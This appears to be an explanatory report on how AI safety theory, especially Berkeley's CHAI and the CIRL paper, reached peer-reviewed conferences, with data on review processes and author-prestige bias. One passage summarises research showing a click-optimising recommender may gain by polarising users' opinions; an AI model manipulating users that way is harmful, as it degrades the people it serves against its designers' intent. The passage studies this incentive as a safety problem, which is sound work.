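# How senior academics, doctoral programmes and industry labs got AI safety theory into peer-reviewed venues

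## The theories, the venues and the three institutions

AI safety theory is mathematical or conceptual work on how to keep advanced AI systems under control and acting as people intend. It produces definitions, theorems and arguments more often than experiments. Universities, company laboratories and donor-funded nonprofits have all employed people to do it. Some of their papers appeared at the leading AI conferences, where other researchers review every submission. Other work on similar problems appeared only in workshops (smaller meetings held alongside a conference), preprints (papers posted publicly without peer review) or internet forum posts. How much did where the researchers worked affect where their work appeared?

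### Assistance games, causal incentives and agent foundations

An assistance game is a model in which a machine helps a person whose goals it does not know and must infer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it as CIRL, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ, the quantity that determines it. In the paper's office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Considering only her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot with no other information would conclude that she wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that infers she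 values the two items about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. The shared reward therefore gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the rules require neither.

Causal incentive analysis uses causal diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to learn about or to influence. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) considered a system that recommends posts to get clicks. They drew an arrow from the choice of post to the user's opinions and another from those opinions to the clicks. Because the choice of post can affect clicks through the user's opinions, the system may gain by changing those opinions, for instance with polarising posts, which its designers did not want. The analyst needs only the arrows, not probabilities, and *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, an earlier preprint (2019), presented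 this as the method's main attraction. Everitt and colleagues also proved their graphical tests sound and complete, meaning that a test finds a possible incentive exactly when at least one model with those arrows contains one.

Agent foundations is the study of idealised reasoning and decision-making, pursued mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its researchers look for places where the standard models of a rational agent fail. Those models usually put the agent outside its environment, as a chess player sits outside the board. But a robot that plans to upgrade its own hardware is part of the world it reasons about. It is also much smaller than that world, and it may have to predict a successor more capable than itself. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski set out these problems in 2018 in *Embedded Agency*, a series of blog posts.

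### How a conference selects papers

Three of the leading conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Papers in the main track, where every paper goes through full review, count most for careers. Procedures differ in detail between conferences, but the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) shows the general sequence.

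Authors submit a paper with at most nine pages of main text, with their names, acknowledgements and any other identifying details removed. Review is double-blind, so the organisers don't tell authors and reviewers each other's identities. A paper that breaks the length or anonymity rules can be rejected without review. Authors also choose one of five contribution types, including "Theory". Reviewers receive separate guidance for each type, so a paper of proofs need not compete on experiments.

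Reviewers then bid for the papers they want to read, and a matching system uses the bids to help assign papers. Each reviewer writes a report and scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. Reviewers also rate their own confidence, and the lowest rating means the assessment is an educated guess.

An area chair, a researcher who oversees the review of a batch of papers, reads the reports and tells the authors which objections matter most. The authors answer in a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters per review. They may include new results but may not submit a revised paper. After discussing each paper with its reviewers, the area chair recommends accepting or rejecting it. The area chair then goes through the recommendations with a senior area chair, who discusses them with the programme chairs, who run the whole selection.

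Scores alone therefore don't decide whether a paper is accepted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes area chairs who fought for papers that reviewers disliked, often successfully, and other papers that failed despite high ratings. The programme chairs had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. Many of the area chairs were new to the job, and the programme chairs conceded that even experienced reviewers may struggle with a topic whose expert community is still forming. AI safety theory was such a topic for much of its history, so a paper on it could easily reach three or four competent reviewers who had never read anything like it.

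The table shows how many papers get through. The counts come from NeurIPS, ICLR (2026) and ICML (2026); the ICML percentage is simple division.

| Main track | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

About one submission in four is accepted, then, but ICLR's rate is higher if we count only papers that received a full decision. Authors withdrew 5,042 submissions, and the organisers rejected another 779 on procedural or content grounds without a full decision. Of the 13,763 that remained, 39% were accepted. The rate also varies from year to year, and the conference's fact sheet gives 32% for 2025 (ICLR, 2026). Submission numbers have grown much more than acceptance rates have shifted. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020, fewer than half its 2025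 total, so someone who submitted a paper on assistance games in 2016 faced a far smaller conference than these figures suggest.

### Workshops, journals, preprints and forum posts

A workshop is easier to enter than the main track. Its organisers propose a theme to the conference and, if it is accepted, usually issue their own call for papers and choose among the submissions. Organisers compete for these places, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals. Many workshops are also non-archival, so a paper presented there doesn't count as published. Under the NeurIPS rules, authors can also submit such a paper to the main track, which lets them use a workshop to try it out, though some safety papers never went beyond a workshop.

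Journals review papers on a rolling schedule. In machine learning they are somewhat less prominent than conferences, and NeurIPS (2026) now runs a track for presenting journal articles, with 88 papers this year. Preprints are not reviewed. Researchers post them on a public server, most often arXiv, to establish a date for the work and let colleagues read it, and many post papers that are also under review elsewhere. On forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on agent foundations appeared, readers comment and vote on posts after publication. Their criticism can be expert and detailed, but it doesn't produce a verdict that a hiring committee would recognise.

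Computer scientists give conferences the weight that most other sciences give journals. The reasons are partly historical, but the usual explanation is speed. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set 6 May as the deadline for papers and 24 September as the date for decisions, about twenty weeks later. A journal can ask for repeated revisions with no fixed end. The fixed date matters a lot in a field where a result may be out of date within a year.

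Institutions have since come to measure their output by conference papers. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) advertised 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, listing the 94 in the main track separately from the 16 in workshops. A dispute in March 2026 showed more directly that these papers matter to careers. The NeurIPS handbook at first excluded institutions under US sanctions, many of them Chinese, and the organisers apologised after a boycott. By then, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, the China Association for Science and Technology had announced countermeasures. One was that it would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative research outputs in its evaluations, which would be a penalty only if such papers normally counted in researchers' favour.

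### CHAI, DeepMind and MIRI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with philanthropic funding. Professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students do its research within the university's usual system of degrees and promotions. Russell and three others in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences wrote the CIRL paper.

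DeepMind is a company laboratory. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 and has funded it since. Its staff are salaried scientists and engineers, many with doctorates. Most of them build AI systems, and a much smaller number work on safety.

Donors fund MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. In the 2010s it employed a small group of researchers to do mathematics full-time, outside any university department. Their jobs did not depend on a degree or a tenure committee. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results internal by default.

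Actual author lists don't divide neatly into these categories. *Agent Incentives* has authors at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Toronto, including Legg, a founder of DeepMind. If the paper benefited from its origins, the company's salaries, the universities' expectations of their students and a founder's standing could all have contributed, but readers can't determine from the paper alone how much each did.

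### Where an institution could make a difference

An employer might affect whether a paper gets written and submitted. A doctoral student normally needs publications to get a job afterwards, while a researcher at a nonprofit whose donors read blog posts may consider a nine-page conference paper a waste of several weeks. This effect can be very large even when reviewers behave as usual. At an acceptance rate of 25%, a group that submits eight average papers can expect two acceptances, whereas a group with excellent mathematics will have none if it doesn't submit. The effect is also hard to observe from outside, because NeurIPS makes rejected papers public only if their authors ask. A group with no publications may have had its papers rejected or may never have submitted any.

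An employer might affect how authors write a paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open with a worry about powerful machines that pursue the wrong objective, but they move quickly to self-driving cars and personal assistants. They also prove that finding the best joint behaviour in their game reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty that many reviewers at a machine-learning conference would know. Everitt and colleagues similarly build on influence diagrams, which decision analysts had used for decades. Besides the recommender, their examples include a university that predicts applicants' grades and wants to avoid discrimination, so a reviewer with no interest in advanced AI could still see a use for the theorems. Their paper combines material from two preprints, which somebody had to select and repackage. An adviser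 who has reviewed hundreds of papers can teach these habits. It's less clear how much harder they are to learn alone from past proceedings. Some of the difference surely comes from the subject, because agent foundations starts where the standard models fail and is therefore awkward to present as an extension of one.

Finally, an employer might affect how reviewers judge a paper. Reviewers might favour a famous name. Double-blind review is meant to prevent this, but NeurIPS permits preprints that carry the authors' names and only instructs reviewers not to look for them. Anonymity sometimes fails altogether. ICLR (2025) disclosed that outsiders had exploited a software flaw to collect the names of authors and reviewers for 45% of the papers at its 2026 conference. An employer can also have a slower influence, even on honest reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper. NeurIPS warns area chairs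 in its handbook that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't". A professor with a dozen students, or a large laboratory, can make a subject familiar over several years, so that reviewers of later papers already accept the problem as real.

People also choose where they work, which makes it harder to tell how much an institution affects what they publish. Someone who likes to prove theorems in established frameworks and wants an academic career will probably apply to a doctoral programme, while someone who thinks those frameworks are the problem may prefer MIRI. The university would then publish more at conferences even if neither institution had changed anyone's behaviour. Comparing papers on the same problem from different institutions reduces this difficulty by keeping the subject roughly fixed, but the researchers' tastes and talents still vary.

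## What a senior professor brought: Stuart Russell and CHAI

Stuart Russell had taught at Berkeley for about thirty years when CHAI opened in 2016. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook on AI. Over 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, according to CHAI's *Our People*, and many AI conference reviewers presumably learned the subject from it. A senior sponsor is an established academic whose post brings a research topic money, students, co-authors and standing. If such a sponsor can help AI safety theory get into a conference's main track, Russell's case should show it.

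The CIRL paper and the centre both date from 2016, but the centre did not produce the paper. The order of events matters for deciding what Russell contributed.

### The 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant would pay for more than half of the first year's spending but only about a sixth of the eventual annual budget.

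Russell's other funding was much smaller. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had already committed most of this money or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a centre without a substantial new source. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for that decision, which was months away, and the selection was very competitive. It knew of no other funder likely to give a large sum soon. Without its grant, there would probably have been no centre in 2016.

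Seven other professors joined the proposal as co-investigators or collaborators. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan were computer scientists at Berkeley, and Tom Griffiths was a psychologist there. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern worked at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Several had built their reputations in other subjects, as Wellman had over decades of work on computational markets and game theory. A donor would have struggled to hire all seven for a new safety institute, but Russell, as a respected colleague, could ask them to put their names to the proposal and give it some of their time.

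Open Philanthropy supported the centre mostly to help build a field. It expected the centre to help curious researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps move into the field, and to let people already working on AI safety spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Its staff were still investigating how new fields form, but they had the impression that successful philanthropists very often paid for new academic centres.

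Open Philanthropy also made the grant because Russell seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and because he had a good reputation throughout the field. Since the grant followed from standing he already had, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from Russell's own influence. A less eminent applicant with the same research plan might have received much less.

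Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and one or more of the funder's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. Even odds look cautious, since Russell's spending estimate for the first year already went up to $2 million. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the outcome. It renewed its support in 2021 with more than twice the money, which suggests that it was satisfied with the centre's reputation but doesn't show what CHAI was spending in August 2018.

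### A paper older than the centre

CHAI's launch notice, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), is dated 29 August. By then the CIRL paper was largely finished. The dates below come from that notice, the conference calendar of NIPS (now NeurIPS), and the posting date of the preprint by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May | Deadline for submitting papers to NIPS |
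| 9 June | CIRL preprint goes online |
| 17–22 July | Authors answer their reviewers |
| 29 August | CHAI announces its launch |
| 27 October | Deadline for final versions of accepted papers |
| 5 December | NIPS opens in Barcelona |

In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Conn (2016) described CIRL as a paper published in August, but the preprint had been public since June. The authors had also replied to the reviewers before the centre launched, so the centre could have helped with the final version at most.

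Russell's existing group produced the paper with earlier safety funding. FLI had selected his project, "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", for $342,727. His team was one of 37 due to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The project's technical abstract, reproduced by Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, comes close to specifying CIRL. It proposes a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning", a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. It also allows for the human and the machine to have different actions available, as they do in the office-supplies example. Kumar listed CIRL among the project's publications. The earliest item there is an article from September 2015, so the project was probably under way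 at least eight months before the NIPS deadline.

So the centre can't have been what got CIRL into a main track. A senior sponsor may still have been, and in one respect the case for that looks stronger, because Russell's group produced the paper on a grant about 6% the size of the later one. Theory is cheap because it needs a student's time and some attention from professors whose salaries the university already pays. For this paper, Russell's post at Berkeley probably mattered more than any large sum of money.

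The paper may even have helped the centre, since donors and prospective students could read it to see what the centre was for. Conn offered it as an example of the research CHAI would do, and Russell told her that the work FLI had funded was "already leading to some surprising new ideas".

### The student and his three advisers

The first author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was a doctoral student, and the other three were his advisers: Dragan, an assistant professor; Abbeel, an associate professor; and Russell, a full professor with a named chair. Hadfield-Menell had started his doctorate at Berkeley in 2013, three years before CHAI opened, so no safety donor had created his place. CHAI says that his research turned towards AI safety while he was there. The sponsor in this case seems to have offered a new subject to a student the university had already admitted.

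Russell also reached other students through a graduate course he taught in spring 2016, "Human-Compatible AI", a phrase the centre later took for its name. About 20 doctoral students from several disciplines and 5 undergraduates attended, and that September Kumar reported that they had kept up weekly group meetings. Because these students were already at the university, they could try out the subject for a term without changing jobs, whereas a nonprofit would have had to hire them or persuade them to study it in their free time.

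CIRL combines established lines of research by its co-authors. Russell and Andrew Ng had published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning at ICML in 2000. Abbeel and Ng had extended the idea to robots that learn a task by watching an expert, at ICML in 2004. Dragan had worked on "legible" motion, in which a robot moves so that an onlooker can tell what it is trying to do. In CIRL, the person acts so that the robot can tell what she is trying to do. The co-authors could therefore cite their earlier work as the paper's foundations, and a reviewer who knew that work would have recognised the problem.

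Abbeel in particular knew the venue. According to Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2016 Venue Overview*, the conference accepted 568 of 2,425 submissions, about 23%. Seven of the accepted papers were Abbeel's, and only one author had more. In its *Author / Submission / Reviewer Instructions*, NIPS also asked at least one author of every submission to volunteer as a reviewer, so a group that submits many papers each year reads many of its competitors' papers.

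Some of this experience probably shows in the paper's design. Its main results are theorems, but it also includes an experiment. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for half of the available time while the robot infers which places she values, then the robot takes over. The robot learns more if she tours the good areas than if she goes to the best spot and stays there, which reveals little about the rest of the map. The experiment measured the robot's regret, the reward it lost because it had to infer her preferences instead of knowing them. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, instructive demonstrations cut the regret from 11.3 to 0.2 when the preferences depended on three features of the map, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when they depended on ten.

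The theorems don't depend on this experiment, but it gives reviewers who have little interest in equilibria something to look at, and it fits within the NIPS limit of eight pages plus references.

### What the reviewers thought

NIPS published the anonymous reviews of the papers it accepted, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues received four lukewarm ones. One reviewer found the work novel but wanted experiments with real data. Another had a "quite mixed" opinion, liking the general framework but calling the theoretical results straightforward and some of the proofs hand-wavy. A third thought the theory was not particularly deep and complained that the first example came only on page 6. The fourth doubted both the technical quality and the novelty, and thought the proof of the reduction to a standard decision model was either wrong or unclear. All four said they had understood the paper reasonably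 well.

NIPS accepted it anyway. The published reviews don't show why. The authors' replies may have satisfied the reviewers, or the area chair may have valued the idea more than the proofs.

NIPS reviewing was double-blind, but a curious reviewer could easily have found the preprint, which had been online under all four authors' names for more than five weeks when they began to answer their reviews. Researchers have run experiments on whether a well-known name changes reviewers' verdicts in general, but nothing in these four reviews suggests much deference to Russell, despite his fame as a textbook author.

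None of the four reviews discusses the safety of advanced AI. They summarise the paper as a contribution to learning from demonstrations or to cooperation between people and robots. The closest any of them comes to discussing safety is a request to explain the King Midas analogy for readers who don't know the story. Reviewers had another reason to accept the paper, because its new model could be useful in robotics whether or not anyone ever builds a dangerous machine. Two of them liked the model but thought little of the theorems.

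CIRL was unusual at NIPS 2016. The Future of Life Institute listed it as a main-conference paper in its report on the conference, and mentioned a workshop on reliable machine learning as another place where people discussed long-term safety problems.

### Permission to work on an unusual topic

Permission is the hardest part of sponsorship to document, because nobody records the topics that students dropped after a discouraging conversation. There is at least good evidence that Russell put his own reputation behind the subject. Kumar listed 19 talks by Russell between November 2015 and June 2016, including talks at Davos, the physics laboratory CERN and the US National Intelligence Council. Russell also co-wrote a rebuttal to a claim in *MIT Technology Review* that real AI scientists weren't worried about an existential threat. A doctoral student whose adviser does this in public doesn't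 have to defend the topic alone. Hadfield-Menell also had all three of his advisers as co-authors, so the people best placed to object to his choice of subject had put their names to it.

Rohin Shah began a Berkeley doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. He became convinced that safe AI was important and joined CHAI in his fourth year, where he worked on systems that help a user without knowing at first what the user wants. CHAI wasn't the source of his conviction, but it allowed him to change subject without leaving his degree, which would have been harder at a university with no such group.

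People at MIRI needed no permission to work on AI safety, and they had close contact with Russell's circle. MIRI's website hosts Hadfield-Menell's slides on CIRL from a 2016 colloquium series. Andrew Critch took leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI and became its first research scientist in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Berkeley students, however, could earn a doctorate while working on AI safety.

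### CHAI since 2016

Open Philanthropy has remained an important funder. In November 2019 it recommended a further $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Its 2021 renewal was for $11,955,246 (an amount updated in April 2024) over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, with the stated purpose of expanding research and student training. In November 2019 it also recommended $705,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit outside the university that hired machine-learning researchers to work with CHAI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*.

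The centre's effect is easier to see in the research that followed CIRL than in CIRL itself. Jaime Fernández Fisac, another Berkeley doctoral student, worked with Griffiths, Dragan, Hadfield-Menell and Vael Gates, one of Griffiths's students, on a more realistic way to solve the game. Earlier solutions had assumed that the person and the robot were perfectly rational and could coordinate in advance. Fisac and his colleagues instead used models from cognitive science, so that the person tries to teach and the robot interprets her actions as teaching, without assuming that she is perfectly rational. This needed a psychologist as well as roboticists, and the centre's investigators included both, though they were all already at Berkeley and might have worked together without the centre.

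By the early 2020s CHAI was publishing steadily. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counted 32 papers by its student researchers in the twelve months to April 2023, and four students finished doctorates. Russell's own list for roughly the same period includes five papers at ICML and one at ICLR, nearly all co-written with students or recent graduates. The report lists *The Expertise Problem*, by Rachel Freedman and Oliver Daniels-Koch, as a NeurIPS 2022 conference paper, but elsewhere says it won an award at a NeurIPS workshop. Other papers on the lists concern general reinforcement learning or recommender systems, so 32 is not a count of main-track papers in AI safety theory.

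CHAI was still active in 2026, when it invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop, on the Californian coast in June. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) suggested fifteen areas for posters. One combined assistance games with human–AI collaboration, and others covered large language models, interpretability and governance. The theory that launched the centre is now a small part of what its guests discuss. If the term of the 2021 grant hasn't changed, the money runs out at about this time, and the centre will need a renewal or another donor.

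### How much depended on one person

Russell is hard to replace. Of the seven research fellows on CHAI's staff page, which is not fully up to date, five name him as their supervisor, mentor or collaborator. Open Philanthropy paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote his book *Human Compatible*. The sum was small, but funders rarely publicise a whole centre by promoting one professor's book, which suggests how much CHAI relies on him. His time is also limited. In the year covered by the progress report, he gave hundreds of talks and interviews and met officials on several continents, which left him less time to read drafts.

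CHAI's students would still have supervisors without Russell. Abbeel and Dragan ran their own laboratories, and some students already had other advisers. Olivia Watkins, for instance, worked under Abbeel and Trevor Darrell. A successor would find it harder to take over Russell's fundraising and public advocacy for AI safety. In 2016 Open Philanthropy could think of nobody else as senior and as committed, so a model that depends on someone like him is difficult for other universities to copy.

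Russell may simply have attracted students who would have published anyway, and there is a good deal of truth in this explanation. Hadfield-Menell arrived with a master's degree from MIT, where he had worked with Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, and joined one of the strongest AI departments in the world. Abbeel's six other papers at NIPS 2016 suggest that a good student in that group had a fair chance of getting a paper on some subject into the main track.

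But Hadfield-Menell seems much less likely to have published on assistance games without Russell. The core idea was in Russell's grant proposal, and Hadfield-Menell's interests shifted after he came to Berkeley. He may well have arrived able to write a NIPS paper and found his subject there. If so, Russell could have contributed a lot to the presence of AI safety theory at NIPS while adding almost nothing to the number of papers.

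Daniel Filan, by contrast, seems to have been interested in safety before he studied under Russell. In 2016 he worked with Tom Everitt, later the lead author of *Agent Incentives*, on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals. Students like Filan became more likely to apply once CHAI was well known, so its later publication record mixes the effects of training and recruitment. This is less of a concern for CIRL, whose first author enrolled three years before the centre existed, but CIRL is only one paper. A better test would compare CHAI's students with equally strong applicants whom it narrowly turned down, but universities don't publish the names of rejected applicants.

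## Does a well-known author change the reviewers' verdict?

The four reviews of the CIRL paper show little deference to Russell, but they can't show how the same reviewers would have judged the paper if its authors had been unknown. Testing that requires an experiment with many reviewers, only some of whom see the authors' names. Researchers have run such experiments in finance and web search, and others have analysed ICLR's public review records. None of these studies tested AI safety papers, so their results apply to papers like CIRL only by analogy.

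### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's prominence affects reviewers' verdicts. It used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some of those who agreed saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The paper had been kept offline so that reviewers couldn't look it up.

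The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers who had agreed to take part before they saw an author's name. The table shows their recommendations as percentages.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| None | 48.2 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| Smith | 22.5 | 18.6 | 38.2 | 20.6 |

Showing Smith's name more than halved the rejections compared with the anonymous version, and showing Inoua's raised them by about 17 percentage points. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although the data were the same. Heavily cited reviewers were as influenced by the names as the rest.

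A novice may lose less than this in ordinary single-blind review, where reviewers know who the authors are. Huber and colleagues also named Inoua in some of the invitations to review. Reviewers who accepted those invitations were milder than those who learned his name later, and his disadvantage relative to the anonymous version was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

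The experiment used one paper and one pair of authors, and a Nobel laureate is an extreme case of a well-known author. A doctoral student's paper usually names both the student and the adviser, but no reviewer saw both names together, so the experiment didn't test the condition most relevant to CIRL. Reviewers might treat a student's paper as the adviser's, or they might discount a famous name that appears on dozens of papers a year.

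An institution's prestige seems to matter less than an individual author's. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, varying the authors' country and university. They found only weak evidence that either changed the ratings. Perhaps reviewers infer less from a university's name than from a laureate's. People may also rate an abstract in a survey differently from a full paper whose acceptance depends on them.

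### Famous authors at a computer science conference

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, is closer to the venues where AI safety theory appeared. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the conference's reviewers into two groups. Each of the 500 papers normally went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Tomkins and colleagues ended the experiment before the reviewers discussed the papers because they didn't want it to affect any paper's chances.

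They counted an author as famous if the author had at least three earlier papers at WSDM and at least 100 publications overall. Only 57 people qualified. The definition therefore measures standing at WSDM, and the author of a celebrated textbook who had never published there would not have counted as famous. The top universities were the world's leading 50 in computer science, and the top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook.

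The results are odds multipliers, which are easy to misread. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a paper has a 20% chance of a positive score from a given reviewer, its odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The multiplier for a famous author is 1.63, which raises the odds to about 0.41. That is a probability of 0.41/1.41, or 29%, so a famous name adds about nine percentage points in this example. The table repeats the calculation for the other two multipliers, with a range from each estimate's 95% confidence interval.

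| Author visible to the reviewer | Odds multiplier | Chance of a positive score, from 20% | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 1.63 | 29% | 21–39% |
| Top university | 1.58 | 28% | 21–36% |
| Top company | 2.10 | 34% | 25–46% |

The ranges are wide, and the lowest values for a famous author and a top university are close to no effect. Under the model, a paper with both would get both multipliers, which takes it from 20% to 39%. These figures describe one reviewer's recommendation. Acceptance also depends on the other reviewers, the discussion and the number of places, none of which the experiment covered.

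Reviewers who could see authors' names also bid to review 22% fewer papers than those who couldn't, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. This could particularly help papers on unfamiliar subjects, since a reviewer may volunteer for an odd-looking paper because its author's earlier work was good. The two groups gave similar average scores, so seeing the names seems to have changed which papers reviewers favoured without making them more generous overall.

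*The role of author identities in peer review* notes that the method has had critics. One possible problem is the measure of each paper's quality, which Tomkins and colleagues took from the two reviewers who couldn't see the names. These pairs agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38. If famous authors' papers were a little better in ways that the blind reviewers happened to miss, other reviewers might notice the quality without caring about the name, and the model would still count the higher score as an effect of fame. The multipliers could then be too large.

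Other evidence suggests they could be too small. Even reviewers allowed to see authors' names received PDFs without them, so the reminder of who wrote each paper was weak. Tomkins and colleagues also collected three earlier estimates of the advantage of a famous author, which correspond to odds multipliers between about 3 and 5. In the finance experiment, Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a "reject" by about 3.2 compared with no name. It seems safe to conclude that fame helps when reviewers can see it, but the size of the advantage varies a lot between settings.

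### What changed when ICLR hid the names

ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, and it moved from single-blind to double-blind review for its 2018 conference. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, compared papers from before and after the change. They ranked papers by how often other researchers had cited the authors and split each year's submissions into thirds. Scores in the most prestigious third fell significantly once reviewers could no longer see the authors' names, while scores in the other two thirds didn't change significantly. Acceptances didn't change significantly either, probably because many of the affected papers were good enough to get in anyway. A simpler regression, which assumed that prestige has the same effect at every level, showed no change in scores.

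Unknown authors have gained more from anonymity elsewhere. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) cites a finding by Smirnova and colleagues that a policy of encouraging authors to anonymise their submissions raised low-prestige authors' acceptance by 5.6%.

Sun and colleagues also found that papers rejected under double-blind review later received fewer citations than those rejected before it, which they took as a sign that reviewers had become better at spotting weak work. They offered another explanation that matters for a subject as unusual as AI safety theory. Well-known authors may previously have used their reputations to get risky ideas past doubtful reviewers. Hiding their names would remove that help, so more novel papers would be rejected, and novel papers tend to collect citations slowly. If this is right, a senior sponsor's name is most useful for the strangest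 papers, and double-blind review makes such papers harder for everyone to publish.

Area chairs could favour a prestigious institution even if the reviewers don't. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) compared ICLR papers with the same average score. An author from one of the ten highest-ranked universities was worth as much towards acceptance as an extra 0.15 points on that average. This effect is small. In 2020 ICLR's reviewers could give only 1, 3, 6 or 8, so one of three reviewers moving from 3 to 6 would raise the average by a whole point.

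Three universities, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, accounted for most of the advantage. Papers from Google and DeepMind, which Tran and colleagues treated as one group, had practically none (0.007 points), although 26 of the 115 area chairs worked there. Papers from Microsoft did half a point worse than their scores predicted. Tran and colleagues called their evidence of institutional bias strong, but that seems too confident. When many institutions are tested, chance alone would produce roughly the same pattern of a few winners, one loser and no effect for most. The reputation of a paper's last author, usually the senior one, had a clearer effect. Once they included it in the model, the advantage of a top-ten university was no longer statistically significant.

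### Preprints and other clues

Even under double-blind review, reviewers and area chairs may already have seen a paper. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) reports that 38% of the ICLR 2026 submissions that received a decision had appeared on arXiv before reviewing began. Researchers can therefore look for a prestige effect both where the authors' names were easy to find and where they weren't.

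In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied ICLR decisions from 2019 to 2025, focusing on 10,416 papers whose scores left the outcome open. ICLR accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often than others with the same scores. The gap was 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 in the other. It was 3.4 points when a preprint had revealed the authors before the decision and 0.2 when none had.

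The evidence for the overall gap is weaker than these figures suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues also shuffled the prestige labels at random thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large. For 2019 to 2025, this happened too often to rule out chance. They then repeated the analysis on the 2026 conference, which they had set aside in advance, and found a gap of 2.8 points that passed the test. The contrast between papers with and without preprints has a different weakness, because authors choose whether to post preprints. A prestigious group might post its best papers early, while a less prestigious group posts everything.

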